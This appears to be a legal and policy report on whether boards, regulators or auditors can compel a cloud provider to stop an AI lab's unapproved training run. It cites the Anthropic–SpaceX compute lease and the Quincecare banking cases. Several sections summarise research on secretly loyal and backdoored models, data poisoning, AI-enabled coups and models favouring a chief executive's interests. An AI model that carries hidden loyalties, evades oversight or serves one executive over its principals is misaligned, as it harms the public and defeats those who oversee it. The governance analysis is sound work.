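# Who can instruct a cloud provider to enforce an AI lab's own training policy

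## Whose instructions a cloud provider follows

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, train many of those models on computers they don't own. To train a model, a lab runs a program for days or months on thousands of specialised processors, adjusting the model until it behaves as the lab wants. Some labs own enough processors for this, as Google largely does. Others rent them from a cloud provider, the company that owns and runs the computers.

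Labs also write their own training policies, which set out what data staff may use, what behaviour they may train a model toward, and who must approve a change. The people who run a lab are the best placed to break its policy. The provider owns the computers, so it could in principle refuse a job that violates the policy. But it has promised computing power to a customer, the legal entity that signed the contract, whose executives speak for it.

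For the provider to hold those executives to the policy, someone else must therefore be able to give it binding instructions. That could be a board committee, a regulator, an auditor or a trustee. This report uses "overseer" for any person or body, other than the executives, whose task is to hold the executives to the training policy. An overseer would need an enforcement right, which is a legal right to make the provider stop, hold or refuse a training job.

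### The unapproved run

Suppose a lab rents a large cluster of processors from a cloud provider. The lab's board has adopted a training policy that requires the board's safety committee to approve in writing any change to what the lab trains a model toward. The provider received a copy of the policy during negotiations and has it on file, but the rental contract doesn't mention it.

The chief executive now orders a training run that changes the goals of the lab's next model. The committee has not approved the run, and nobody has asked it to. The provider cannot tell whether the chief executive is in a hurry before a launch, sincerely thinks the committee is wrong, or wants a model that serves the chief executive personally.

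### How the job reaches the machines

The route begins months earlier, when someone with authority signs the lab's rental contract. The provider opens an account in the lab's name and hands over administrator credentials, typically a password and a hardware key, which give full control of the account. Whoever holds them can create logins with fewer permissions for engineers and software, and can write the rules for what each login may do. The holder is usually an infrastructure team that reports, through a manager or two, to the chief executive.

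To start a run, an engineer logs in and submits a short file that lists the code, the location of the data, the model to start from and the number of processors. A scheduling program queues the job and starts it when enough processors are free. Software also checks that the login is genuine, that the customer's own permission rules allow it to start jobs, and that the customer has rented enough capacity, but no step checks the purpose of the run or involves the committee.

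The provider may see even less in a large rental. It may hand over a whole cluster on which the lab installs its own scheduler, so individual jobs never pass through the provider's systems. The provider then sees only electricity use, network traffic and broken parts, and can't refuse a particular job. It can cut off machines or suspend the account, but either step would stop the lab's legitimate work along with the unapproved run.

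The chief executive relies on someone else to submit the job, and that person might object. But this kind of work is increasingly done by AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the labs have disclosed about them. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those. The labs reported these figures using their own measures, so they are hard to compare, but they all suggest that orders pass through fewer employees before they are carried out.

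For now, people still make the large decisions. Pistillo and colleagues list these decision-makers as officers responsible for the lab's safety policy, chief scientists, chief executives, and safety and security committees. In the unapproved run, two of these decision-makers disagree, and only one has subordinates with login access.

A valid login is normally enough for a cloud provider to follow an instruction, partly because the login is the only thing it can check. The provider can verify a credential instantly, but it has no access to the minutes of a board committee. Commercial contracts also tend to make the customer responsible for whatever happens under its credentials, so the provider doesn't have to find out who is using them. Finally, customers pay for privacy, and a lab would not put its most valuable model on machines whose owner read through every job.

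Even prosecutors may have trouble charging an insider who used a valid login. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI models from secret tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) considered how US prosecutors might charge an insider who corrupts a model. If a foreign government is involved, the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies. Otherwise the likely charge is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether that statute covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

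### Who speaks for the customer

A company acts through people, whom lawyers call its agents, even to log in or sign something. The law of agency determines when an agent's act counts as the company's.

The simplest basis is actual authority, the power that the company has given an officer to act for it. A board normally gives its chief executive wide power over daily business. Whether that power covers the unapproved run depends on how the board framed the training policy. If the board made the committee's approval a limit on the chief executive's powers, the chief executive has no actual authority to order the run. If the policy is only a rule of conduct, breaking it may be a reason to dismiss the chief executive, but the order is still the company's. Internal policies are often vague about which of these applies, and a lab that wants outsiders to rely on its policy would have to make this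 explicit.

An officer who lacks the power to give an instruction may still bind the company through apparent authority, which is the power an outsider may reasonably believe the officer has, given how the company has presented that officer. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a standard English example, a property company let one of its directors act as managing director although the board had never appointed him. He hired a firm of architects, and the company refused to pay them. The Court of Appeal held that the company had to pay, because the board had allowed him to act as managing director and a managing director of a property company would ordinarily hire architects. US law reaches similar results, also requiring that the outsider's belief be reasonable and based on something the company itself did.

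The chief executive of an AI lab is in a strong position under this test. The company has given that person the title, and a training job on processors the lab has already rented is about the most ordinary order a provider could receive. Unlike a sale of the whole company, which would put an outsider on inquiry, a training run looks routine.

I think the copy of the policy in the provider's files makes little difference, although an outsider who knows that an officer lacks authority cannot claim to have believed otherwise.

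The provider can learn from the document that certain runs need approval, but not that this run is one of them or that the approval is missing. English courts dealt with a similar gap in *Royal British Bank v Turquand* in 1856. A company's directors could borrow only with a shareholders' resolution, and the court held that a bank that lent to them could assume the resolution existed. Outsiders may generally assume that a company has followed its own procedures, unless they know or have good reason to suspect otherwise.

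A message from the committee would give the provider that reason. If the committee's chair wrote to the provider that the committee had not approved the run, the provider could hardly keep believing that the chief executive had authority to order it. The provider might lose the right to charge for the run. It might also be free to refuse the run, since an order that the chief executive had no power to give does not count as an order from the customer.

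The provider may decline the job, but it doesn't have to, and declining is risky. If the chair's account is wrong, the policy is no longer in force, or the policy has an exception for urgent work, the provider has broken its contract and may owe the lab for every day that an expensive cluster stood idle. If it runs the job, it can point to a valid login, so most providers would run it. Banks sometimes have a stricter duty to question an order from a customer's leadership, which a later section covers, but no general rule puts that duty on a company that rents out computers.

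### Who can enforce the contract

Agency law determines whose orders count as the customer's. If the provider follows the wrong order, contract law determines who can complain. By default, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and here those are the provider and the lab.

The safety committee is part of the company because it is a committee of the board. Under this rule, a proper board resolution delivered to the provider would be an instruction from the customer, and it would outrank the chief executive's. But the committee has no established way to reach the provider. The provider's contact list names the people the executives chose, the committee has no login, and the support desk has no procedure for verifying an email from a director it doesn't know.

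Regulators, auditors and trustees have the more basic problem that they are not the customer. The main way around this in contract law is to make the overseer a third-party beneficiary, someone who did not sign the contract but may enforce it because the signatories intended that. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets such a person enforce a term if the contract expressly says so, and in some cases if the term is meant to benefit them. US courts also look for an intention to benefit the outsider. Commercial contracts often contain a sentence that excludes third-party rights.

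A lab's training policy does not by itself impose any duty on a cloud provider. The lab wrote the policy for its own use, and the provider never promised to follow it. Receiving a copy does not make the provider a party to it. The provider has a duty to follow the policy only if the policy becomes a term of a contract the provider signs, or if a legislature or regulator imposes that duty.

### The worry about secret loyalties

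Companies break their own policies fairly often, and the usual remedies (dismissal, lawsuits and fines) come afterwards. The case for stopping a training run before it starts rests on the fear that a lab's leaders could build a model that secretly works for them.

The fullest statement of the fear is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group, or one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems that replace them might be loyal to a single leader. In the scenario most relevant here, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which end up in armies and government offices. Forethought regards leaders within AI projects as the greatest source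 of this risk, ahead of foreign adversaries. It also says the danger depends on AI much more capable than the systems of 2025.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. It names an executive at an AI company as one possible beneficiary. According to the paper, people can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and audits that examine only a model's answers miss them. A secretly loyal model could help someone seize power only if it could scheme on their behalf across many situations. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time still lacked the intelligence and independence to do this, though they expected that to change soon.

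AI models may show a milder kind of loyalty without any tampering. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, told AI models that they reported to a chief executive and asked for advice on investment spending. When the chief executive's bonus depended on current earnings, the models were significantly more likely to recommend cuts, which raise those earnings. The effect disappeared when the bonus depended on something the cuts could not influence. General disclosures of the conflict of interest did not eliminate the effect, though some changes to the models' instructions helped. The experiment concerned budgets, so it does not show that an agent would allow an unapproved training run because its boss wanted one. Still, it is a reason to be wary of relying on AI staff to object.

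### What the literature recommends about executives

Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. They note that junior engineers with hands-on access are also dangerous, but single out executives because ordinary insider defences work poorly against them. Senior leaders can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the reviews meant to catch them. The defences the report proposes include multi-party authorisation, which prevents anyone from changing training data, updating the filters that screen it, or deploying a model alone.

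This advice is sensible, but it doesn't address the chief executive's power. If the lab runs the authorisation system, a chief executive who can override security controls can presumably override this one too. The report also recommends that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle join a centre where labs, data-centre operators and security agencies share information about threats. Membership would let a cloud provider hear about an attack, but it would not entitle anyone to make the provider hold a training job.

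Forethought likewise wants security that holds against the most senior insiders. It suggests dividing development among separate teams, having several people review all code, and storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that later tampering can be detected. It also wants to spread decision-making authority through strong independent boards, several competing AI projects, contracts that let governments veto especially dangerous projects, and international agreements. An independent board would be like the safety committee of the unapproved run, which has oversight authority on paper but no way to reach the machines. The government veto comes closer to an enforcement right, but it would apply to the lab, and none of the four proposals gives anyone a right against the owner of the computers.

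The conference paper on secret loyalties argues that governance and public scrutiny may deal with loyalties a lab admits to, but that secret ones are built to evade oversight and so need a technical remedy. This is a serious objection to relying on a check at the provider. A chief executive could corrupt the training data without visibly changing the approved run. A committee could sign off on such a run in good faith, and the provider would start it. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

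The objection shows that a check at the provider cannot detect a secret loyalty, but the check could still have a smaller benefit. If the provider must refuse unapproved runs, a chief executive can no longer bypass the committee and has to deceive it, which takes planning and probably accomplices. Forethought argues that many people who might seize power are opportunists who act when they get an easy chance, so even removable safeguards would stop many attempts. If that is right, the smaller benefit is worth having, but the argument rests on a guess about character that nobody has data on.

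The recommendations thus give no one the right to enforce the policy. A government agency is the obvious candidate, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, warns that the only agencies able to monitor models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has enormous leverage over the labs. An agency with the power to stop a disloyal training run could also pressure a lab by threatening to stop a legitimate one.

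### Four questions for every case

Other industries, and lately some AI companies, have had to decide when a service provider may or must disregard the person who seems to be in charge. Their arrangements differ widely but can be compared using four questions.

In the unapproved run, only the customer has the right to instruct the provider. A holder inside the company, such as the committee, knows the policy well but depends on the company for its seats and its information. An outside holder is more independent but needs its own legal basis for instructing the provider.

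**Whom does the right bind?** A right to fine the lab or dismiss its chief executive may be powerful and still give the provider no reason to stop a training run. Forcing the provider to stop the machines during the run requires a right that binds the provider.

A provider cannot be expected to judge whether a training run is disloyal. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack in which an AI reviewer failed to pick out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the poisoning worked. An objective trigger for enforcement, such as a missing signature from the committee, avoids this problem because the provider can check it without judging the lab's motives.

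**Can the chief executive cancel the clause?** Forethought observes that internal company policies are easier to establish than laws but also easier to remove. Neither side of a contract can change it alone, but the chief executive and the cloud provider could agree to delete the clause, and the provider wants to keep a large customer. A third-party beneficiary has some protection. Under the English Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, once the beneficiary has accepted the term or relied on it, the signatories generally need the beneficiary's consent to remove it, unless the contract provides otherwise. The chief executive might also get around the clause without deleting it, by getting the committee's members replaced or by sending the job to a second provider that never signed such a contract.

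## A provider that reserves its own right to stop: the Anthropic–SpaceX lease

In the simplest arrangement, the provider keeps a right to stop serving the lab and decides when to use it, with no overseer involved. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, claimed such a right in May 2026, when it rented a data centre to Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. SpaceX owned data centres because in February it had taken over xAI, Musk's AI lab, whose Grok models compete with Claude.

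### The lease and Musk's condition

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and over 300 megawatts of power. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* attributed the deal to commercial need on both sides. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage were growing at an annual rate of 80-fold, and Grok had never attracted enough users to take up the data centre's full capacity.

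Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" in February. After the announcement, he wrote on X that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed by how they tried to make Claude good for humanity. He added that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI engaged in actions that harm humanity (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*).

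It is doubtful whether the condition was ever a term of the lease. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* for Fortune, pointed out that it was missing from the formal press release and might not be in the contract. A supplier can't normally add a condition to a signed contract by announcing it afterwards, so if the contract has no such clause, Musk's post gave SpaceX no new right to switch anything off.

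### What the securities filings show

SpaceX published a prospectus on 20 May because it was about to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) took the lease's main terms from that document. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount for the first two months, and either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice. The price covered more than the companies had originally announced. According to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*, the prospectus listed about 325,000 processors across Colossus 1 and its larger successor, Colossus II.

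About a week later, Musk described the deal differently, writing that SpaceX had agreed to rent out Colossus for 180 days, not for years. After that, either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quoted him explaining that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the computers back "if compute gets super tight".

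SpaceX amended its prospectus on 1 June. The new text allowed notice only after an initial three months, Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* added those three months to the 90-day notice period to get a minimum of six months. Musk probably meant this minimum when he referred to a 180-day lease, though he seems to have counted the notice period twice.

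The right to leave is much broader than the right Musk announced, because SpaceX can use it without alleging harm or giving any other reason. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, asked SpaceX why it had not filed the agreements in full. SpaceX's lawyers argued that the company did not substantially depend on them, partly because either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences" and partly because other customers would quickly take the capacity (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

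SpaceX's prospectus omits the text of the agreements because of that argument. The exit terms the two companies have disclosed cover dates and notice periods, and none mentions harm to humanity.

### When the 180 days ran out

The 180 days, counted from the announcement, ended on 2 November 2026. The lease continued because the companies had already replaced its terms. Anthropic's 26 October registration statement for its own planned share sale described several agreements with SpaceX's AI subsidiary, signed and amended between May and October. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on terms running into 2029. It expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, probably in December.

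The new agreements also prevent either company from giving notice of termination until their initial periods end, in January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. The June terms had allowed notice from about August 2026. With 90 days' notice, the first agreement could end in April 2027 and the second in late May or June.

Even so, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts circulated on X on 11 November and suggested that the deal would not last beyond the middle of 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but he expected the opposite. A week later he told a New York Times conference that Anthropic would most likely want another ten gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Anthropic has not announced such an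 order, and there were no reports of either company giving notice.

The postponement makes the missing clause more important. Until January 2027 SpaceX can't end the lease without cause, so it could stop serving Anthropic only if Anthropic broke the contract or if the contract does contain a right to reclaim the computers. After that, SpaceX can end the lease for any reason with 90 days' notice, so an executive who began an unapproved run on the day it gave notice would have that long to finish.

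### What the large cloud providers' standard terms allow

SpaceX is new to renting out computers, while Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud have done it for much longer and publish standard agreements. A lab that spends billions negotiates its own contract, but the standard agreements are a good guide to what a provider asks for when it writes the terms itself. The wording below is from versions in force in 2024, including AWS's May 2024 customer agreement. The companies revise these documents often.

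The agreements use the account to determine who may give instructions. AWS holds the customer responsible for everything that happens under the customer's account, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you". Google makes the customer responsible for any use of its account, and Microsoft leaves the customer to control who uses the service. Under terms like these, the unapproved run counts as the customer's own.

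The providers keep rights to suspend service, mainly to protect themselves and other users. Google can suspend a customer that fails to correct a breach of its acceptable use policy within 24 hours of a request. It can suspend service immediately if it suspects an outsider has broken into the account, or if the customer's activity threatens Google's network. Microsoft may suspend service while the customer is in material breach of the agreement. Acceptable use policies forbid things like hacking and spam but don't mention a customer's internal rules.

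AWS reserves the broadest right to suspend. It may suspend an account immediately, on notice, if it determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could expose AWS or anyone else to liability, or could be fraudulent. If the chair of the safety committee wrote to AWS that the chief executive had no authority to order a run, AWS could perhaps treat the run as possibly fraudulent and suspend the cluster while it investigated. That is a generous reading of a clause that AWS presumably wrote for problems like stolen credit cards, and the clause doesn't require AWS to act on the letter.

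None of the three agreements includes a procedure for resolving a dispute within the customer over who controls the account. In practice, the outcome tends to depend on who has technical control. A customer locked out of its account proves its identity through the email address, phone number or internet domain linked to the account. At a lab, the IT staff manage all of these and answer to the executives, so a board committee that wanted control of the account against the executives' wishes would probably need a court order.

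Outsiders are in an even weaker position because the AWS agreement "does not create any third-party beneficiary rights", apart from a narrow exception, and Google's and Microsoft's agreements have similar clauses. An auditor or trustee therefore can't rely on the standard terms, even if the provider knows the lab appointed them to oversee training. The lab and the provider would have to write an exception into their contract. A later section covers how outsiders gain such rights.

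Anthropic's negotiated contracts with these companies seem to leave them less freedom than SpaceX has. Infobae, citing the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, reported that most of the contracts can't be cancelled unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, and that Anthropic must pay even for capacity it doesn't use. To stop an unapproved run under such a contract, a provider would need to find a breach, and breaking the training policy would count as one only if the contract included the policy in its terms.

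### Refusing without a clear right

A customer that loses service can quickly take its provider to court, as Microsoft found in 2025. On 18 July the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft owns about 49 percent. Within days Microsoft cut off services that Nayara used for its daily work, including email and Teams. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, arguing that it had paid for its licences in full, that Microsoft had given it no warning, and that neither Indian nor US law required Microsoft to apply European sanctions to an Indian company.

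The case ended without a ruling on whether the suspension was lawful, so it doesn't establish that Microsoft broke its contract. But Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, within about two days of the lawsuit, even though it could cite a public act of the European Union to justify the suspension. A provider that refused a training run because of a letter from one director would have a much weaker justification.

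AWS did better in January 2021, when it suspended Parler, a social network, over posts that encouraged violence around the attack on the US Capitol. Parler asked a federal court in Seattle to order AWS to restore its service, arguing that the contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. The judge refused, in part because the contract also allowed AWS to act immediately when a customer broke its rules.

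A provider without such a clause could face an order to resume service, a claim for damages, or both. The standard agreements of AWS, Microsoft and Google limit most claims to roughly what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. That limit is low for a small customer, but at Anthropic's expected rate of $3.1 billion a month, a similar limit would be about $37 billion. Even if the lab recovered far less, the provider might lose about $100 million in rent for every day the machines stood idle.

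The lab's executives would normally decide whether to sue, and in the unapproved run the chief executive would want to. The board could overrule them and drop the claim. A provider that sided with the committee would be betting that the rest of the board supported the committee.

### Whose judgement the right serves

If the SpaceX contract contains the condition Musk described, SpaceX alone would hold the right. This has the advantage that SpaceX could act without waiting for a committee or a court. But the decision would largely be Musk's, since he is SpaceX's chief executive and chairs its board. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that his shares would let him control the election of the board's members. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, put the chance of the deal surviving two years at 80 percent and attributed the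 remaining 20 percent to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

SpaceX is also free not to use this right. If Anthropic's board told SpaceX about an unapproved run, SpaceX could keep the machines running without breaking any promise to the board. An enforcement right would let an overseer require SpaceX to stop them.

Harm to humanity is a very subjective trigger for a contract, and Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counts. The condition also concerns what an AI does, so it would normally apply only after Anthropic had trained and deployed the model. An unapproved training run that gave a model a secret loyalty would harm nobody while it was under way. A lab could also follow its training policy fully and still lose its computers if one of its approved models did something that Musk judged harmful.

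Anthropic's chief executive could not delete the clause alone, but Anthropic and SpaceX could delete it together. They rewrote their agreements several times in six months, including to postpone SpaceX's exit, and needed nobody else's consent. The chief executive could also move the training run to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because Anthropic rents computers from them too.

If SpaceX took back a whole data centre to stop one training run, it would probably cut off Anthropic's customers as well. The Next Web noted that Anthropic used the extra capacity to raise customers' usage limits, so a good part of it probably runs finished models. Anthropic would also keep the model it was training, because the terms in the prospectus, according to Tesla Mag, include Anthropic's ownership of its models and data.

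The arrangement has no value for Grok, because SpaceX trains Grok in its own data centre. The provider and the lab are the same company, with Musk as chief executive. If he wanted to break Grok's training policy, SpaceX could enforce it only by refusing his order.

### Whether the right might deter anyway

SpaceX's right to stop may still make a lab's leaders more careful, even though nobody can compel SpaceX to use it. A chief executive considering an unapproved run has to allow for the chance that someone will tell the provider, and can't predict how it will react. The right's vagueness may even help, because an executive can design a run to satisfy a precise rule but can't be sure what Musk would consider harmful.

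Losing the capacity would certainly hurt Anthropic, whose prospectus warns of significant risk to its business if it can't secure enough computing power. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the dates in the company's contracts and found that the SpaceX agreements could end before the planned replacement capacity arrives. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans, but replacing hundreds of thousands of processors during a shortage takes time.

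The threat is less convincing from SpaceX's side. A single customer supplied 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified that customer as Anthropic. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily rent the computers to someone else, but it said this while arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported that Musk had warned SpaceX engineers that wasting processors was a firing offence, given what Anthropic and Google were paying for the same capacity. A company that values its processors this highly might take them back for its own models or for a better offer, but it seems very unlikely to give up billions of dollars because a committee signature is missing.

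Deterrence also requires some chance of getting caught. When a single tenant rents an entire data centre, the owner may not see individual jobs, so SpaceX would probably learn of an unapproved run only from a whistleblower or the press. A provider that hears of a problem can at least raise it with others, as Amazon did when it warned about Anthropic's models, which a later section covers.

The deterrent could also pressure a lab into changing its training for the worse. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* quoted Musk's complaint from February that Claude was hostile to white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men, and his demand that Anthropic fix it. He had no leverage over Anthropic then, but as its landlord he could repeat the demand and threaten to withdraw the data centre. Anthropic's executives might find it easier to change how they train Claude than to find new computers.

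## When a service provider must question a chief executive's order: Singularis v Daiwa

SpaceX may stop serving Anthropic, but nobody can make it do so. By contrast, English courts have since the 1960s required a bank to hold certain payment orders, even from a director with full signing powers, until it has checked that the company authorised them. The best-known modern example is *Singularis v Daiwa*, in which the director owned the whole company and so had more power over it than almost any chief executive of an AI lab has over the lab.

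### The broker that paid out $204 million

Singularis was a Cayman Islands company that managed the personal wealth of Maan Al Sanea, a Saudi billionaire. Al Sanea was its only shareholder and its chairman, president and treasurer. The board had six other directors, including his wife, his daughter and a former World Bank official, but none influenced how he ran the company. He also owned a separate group of companies, the Saad Group.

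Singularis bought shares with money it borrowed from Daiwa, the London arm of a Japanese investment bank. On 31 May 2009 news broke that the Saudi authorities had frozen Al Sanea's assets, and within days the rating agencies cut the Saad Group to junk or default. Daiwa sold the shares and recovered its loan, which left about $204 million belonging to Singularis. Daiwa's head of compliance then emailed colleagues, warning them to take care over any request to pay it out.

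Between 12 June and 27 July, Daiwa paid out the whole sum on Al Sanea's orders. It made eight payments, five to a Saad hospital company and three to Saad companies that managed aircraft. Mondaq's *Take Care With Quincecare* describes the largest, of $180 million. Daiwa asked what the money was for, and Singularis replied that it was settling a debt to a Saad trading company. When Daiwa had still not paid two days later, Singularis produced an agreement under which it had supposedly promised to cover the hospital's running costs for 2009. Daiwa replied within 30 minutes that its compliance team was fully satisfied. The trial judge later found that the agreement was a sham.

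Al Sanea put Singularis into liquidation that August. The liquidators, who collect a failed company's assets for its creditors, sued Daiwa in 2014. The trial judge found that Daiwa's staff had been honest but negligent, and Daiwa appealed all the way to the UK Supreme Court. Lady Hale (2019), in *Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd*, listed the warning signs:

- Daiwa knew that Al Sanea and his group were in dire financial trouble.
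- It knew that Singularis might have other large creditors with an interest in the money.
- It had plenty of evidence that something was seriously wrong with the way Al Sanea operated the account.
- It was aware that the hospital agreement might be a front.
- It handled these payments very differently from earlier ones, which, according to Jones, in *Banks’ liability for fraudulent withdrawals by authorised individuals*, staff had discussed at length.

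Daiwa's staff all agreed that the account needed watching, and each assumed that someone else was doing it.

The judge awarded Singularis $152.8 million after a 25 percent reduction for the company's own fault, though Daiwa had wanted at least 80 percent. In the Court of Appeal's *Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd* (2018), Sir Geoffrey Vos gave two main grounds for the reduction. The company was answerable for Al Sanea's deceit, and the other directors never contacted Daiwa although they knew the company was in difficulty. Similarly, if members of a lab's safety committee knew of an unapproved run and never wrote to the provider, their silence could count against the lab.

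### Why Daiwa could not blame the company

Daiwa's main defence was that Al Sanea was effectively Singularis. If the law treated his fraud as the company's own, the company had cheated itself and had little basis to complain that Daiwa had failed to stop it.

Hale rejected the argument that the director's fraud counted as the company's. A company is legally separate from its owners and directors, and whether a director's knowledge counts as the company's depends on why the question has arisen. Here it arose because a bank had failed to protect a company from someone the company trusted with its money. If that person's fraud counted as the company's, the bank's duty would be worthless in the cases where companies need it. Hale added that Daiwa's defences would have failed even if the fraud had counted as the company's. The loss resulted from Daiwa's carelessness, and a court could reduce the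 damages to reflect the company's share of the blame.

### From Quincecare to Philipp

The duty takes its name from the 1988 case *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*. Barclays lent £400,000 to a company that was buying four chemist's shops, and the company's chairman stole most of the money. Barclays won because it had no reason to suspect him, but the judge, Mr Justice Steyn, set out a test that later courts adopted. A bank must not carry out an order while it is "on inquiry", meaning that it has reasonable grounds, though not necessarily proof, for believing that the order is an attempt to steal the company's money. According to Mondaq, no English court found a bank in breach of this duty during the next 25 years, until Singularis.

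Steyn assumed that the chairman's order was valid, so he had to weigh the bank's duty to obey it against its duty to take care. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Lord Leggatt (2023) concluded that this was a mistake. Criminals had tricked Fiona Philipp and her husband into sending £700,000, most of their savings, to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She sued Barclays for carrying out the orders, which she had given herself. The Supreme Court held that a bank has no general duty to protect customers from their own genuine orders.

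Leggatt kept the result in cases like Singularis but gave it a different basis. An agent has authority only to act honestly in the principal's interests, since nobody would sensibly agree to let an agent defraud them. A director who orders a payment to steal from the company therefore has no actual authority to do so. He normally still has apparent authority, because the company told the bank that he could sign. But the bank can't rely on his apparent authority if it has reason to doubt him and fails to make the checks a reasonable banker would.

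If the bank pays anyway and the order was unauthorised, the bank has broken its duty of care. It also can't take the money from the customer's account, because the order didn't come from the customer. To recover the payment itself, the customer doesn't have to prove that questioning the order would have exposed the fraud.

This reasoning matters outside banking because agency law applies to everyone who deals with a company's representatives. In *Reckitt v Barnett, Pembroke & Slater* (1929), one of the cases Leggatt relied on, a solicitor used a cheque on his client's account to pay the sellers of a Rolls-Royce he had bought for himself. The House of Lords held that the client could recover the money from the sellers.

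### What has counted as notice since Philipp

Customers have tried to turn the duty into a general obligation to look for fraud. The barrister Ian Bergson (2026) argues in *Tacking fraud* that the courts have refused, and that a bank has to ask questions only if something it already knows gives it a reason to. In *Giwa v JNFX* (2025), a case about apparent authority in general, the Court of Appeal confirmed that an outsider need not investigate an agent who has given no cause for doubt.

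Bergson also discusses *Law Debenture v Ukraine*, a 2023 Supreme Court case that resembles the unapproved run more closely because nobody had stolen anything. Ukraine tried to avoid repaying bonds by arguing that its finance minister had issued them in breach of a legal limit on borrowing. The court considered whether a reasonable person in the position of the bondholders' trustee would have made inquiries that revealed the limit and its possible breach. It decided that the trustee had no reason to inquire and could rely on the minister's apparent authority.

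In a dispute that is still going on, the director of Sentinel Broadcast had ordered its bank, Lloyds, to pay £1.078 billion to another company before Sentinel collapsed. Lloyds argued that a director could have authority to give such orders even in breach of his statutory duty to promote the company's success. South Square's *New judgment* (2025) reports that the High Court rejected this argument. The court has yet to decide at trial whether the director lacked authority, according to Chambers' *What were some of the most significant banking litigation cases in 2025*. But it limited the bank's potential liability to specific suspicious payments, as the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *Case Law Update* explains.

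*Moorwand v Hamblin* (2026) shows how hard it is to predict what a court will treat as notice. Fraudsters used a stolen identity to set up a shell company, opened accounts for it with the electronic money firm Moorwand, and defrauded a couple of £160,000. The trial judge found that Moorwand did not have enough reason to suspect the transfers. A High Court judge disagreed, partly because Moorwand had realised when it opened the accounts that it needed to ask more questions, according to Linklaters' *High Court continues to grapple with the scope of the Quincecare duty*. The Court of Appeal restored the trial judge's decision, according to Solicitors Journal's *Moorwand v Hamblin*. CMS's *Moorwand Ltd v Hamblin & Ors* notes that the trial judge applied the duty to payment firms as well as banks, and that nobody challenged this on appeal.

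### The American rules

US law has no single equivalent of the Quincecare duty. The general principles are in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It defines apparent authority much as English law does. An outsider who knows, or has reason to know, that the agent lacks authority can't rely on apparent authority.

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have enacted with local variations, has more precise rules for payments. Section 3-307 covers cheques and similar documents taken from fiduciaries, including company officers. Someone who takes a company cheque has notice that the officer is breaching a duty if they know that the cheque will pay the officer's personal debt or that the deal is for the officer's personal benefit. The taker also has notice if the officer pays a cheque made out to the company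 into an account that belongs to neither the company nor the officer in an official role. But if the company's cheque names the officer personally as payee, the taker has notice only if they actually know of the breach, because officers receive salaries and expenses that way.

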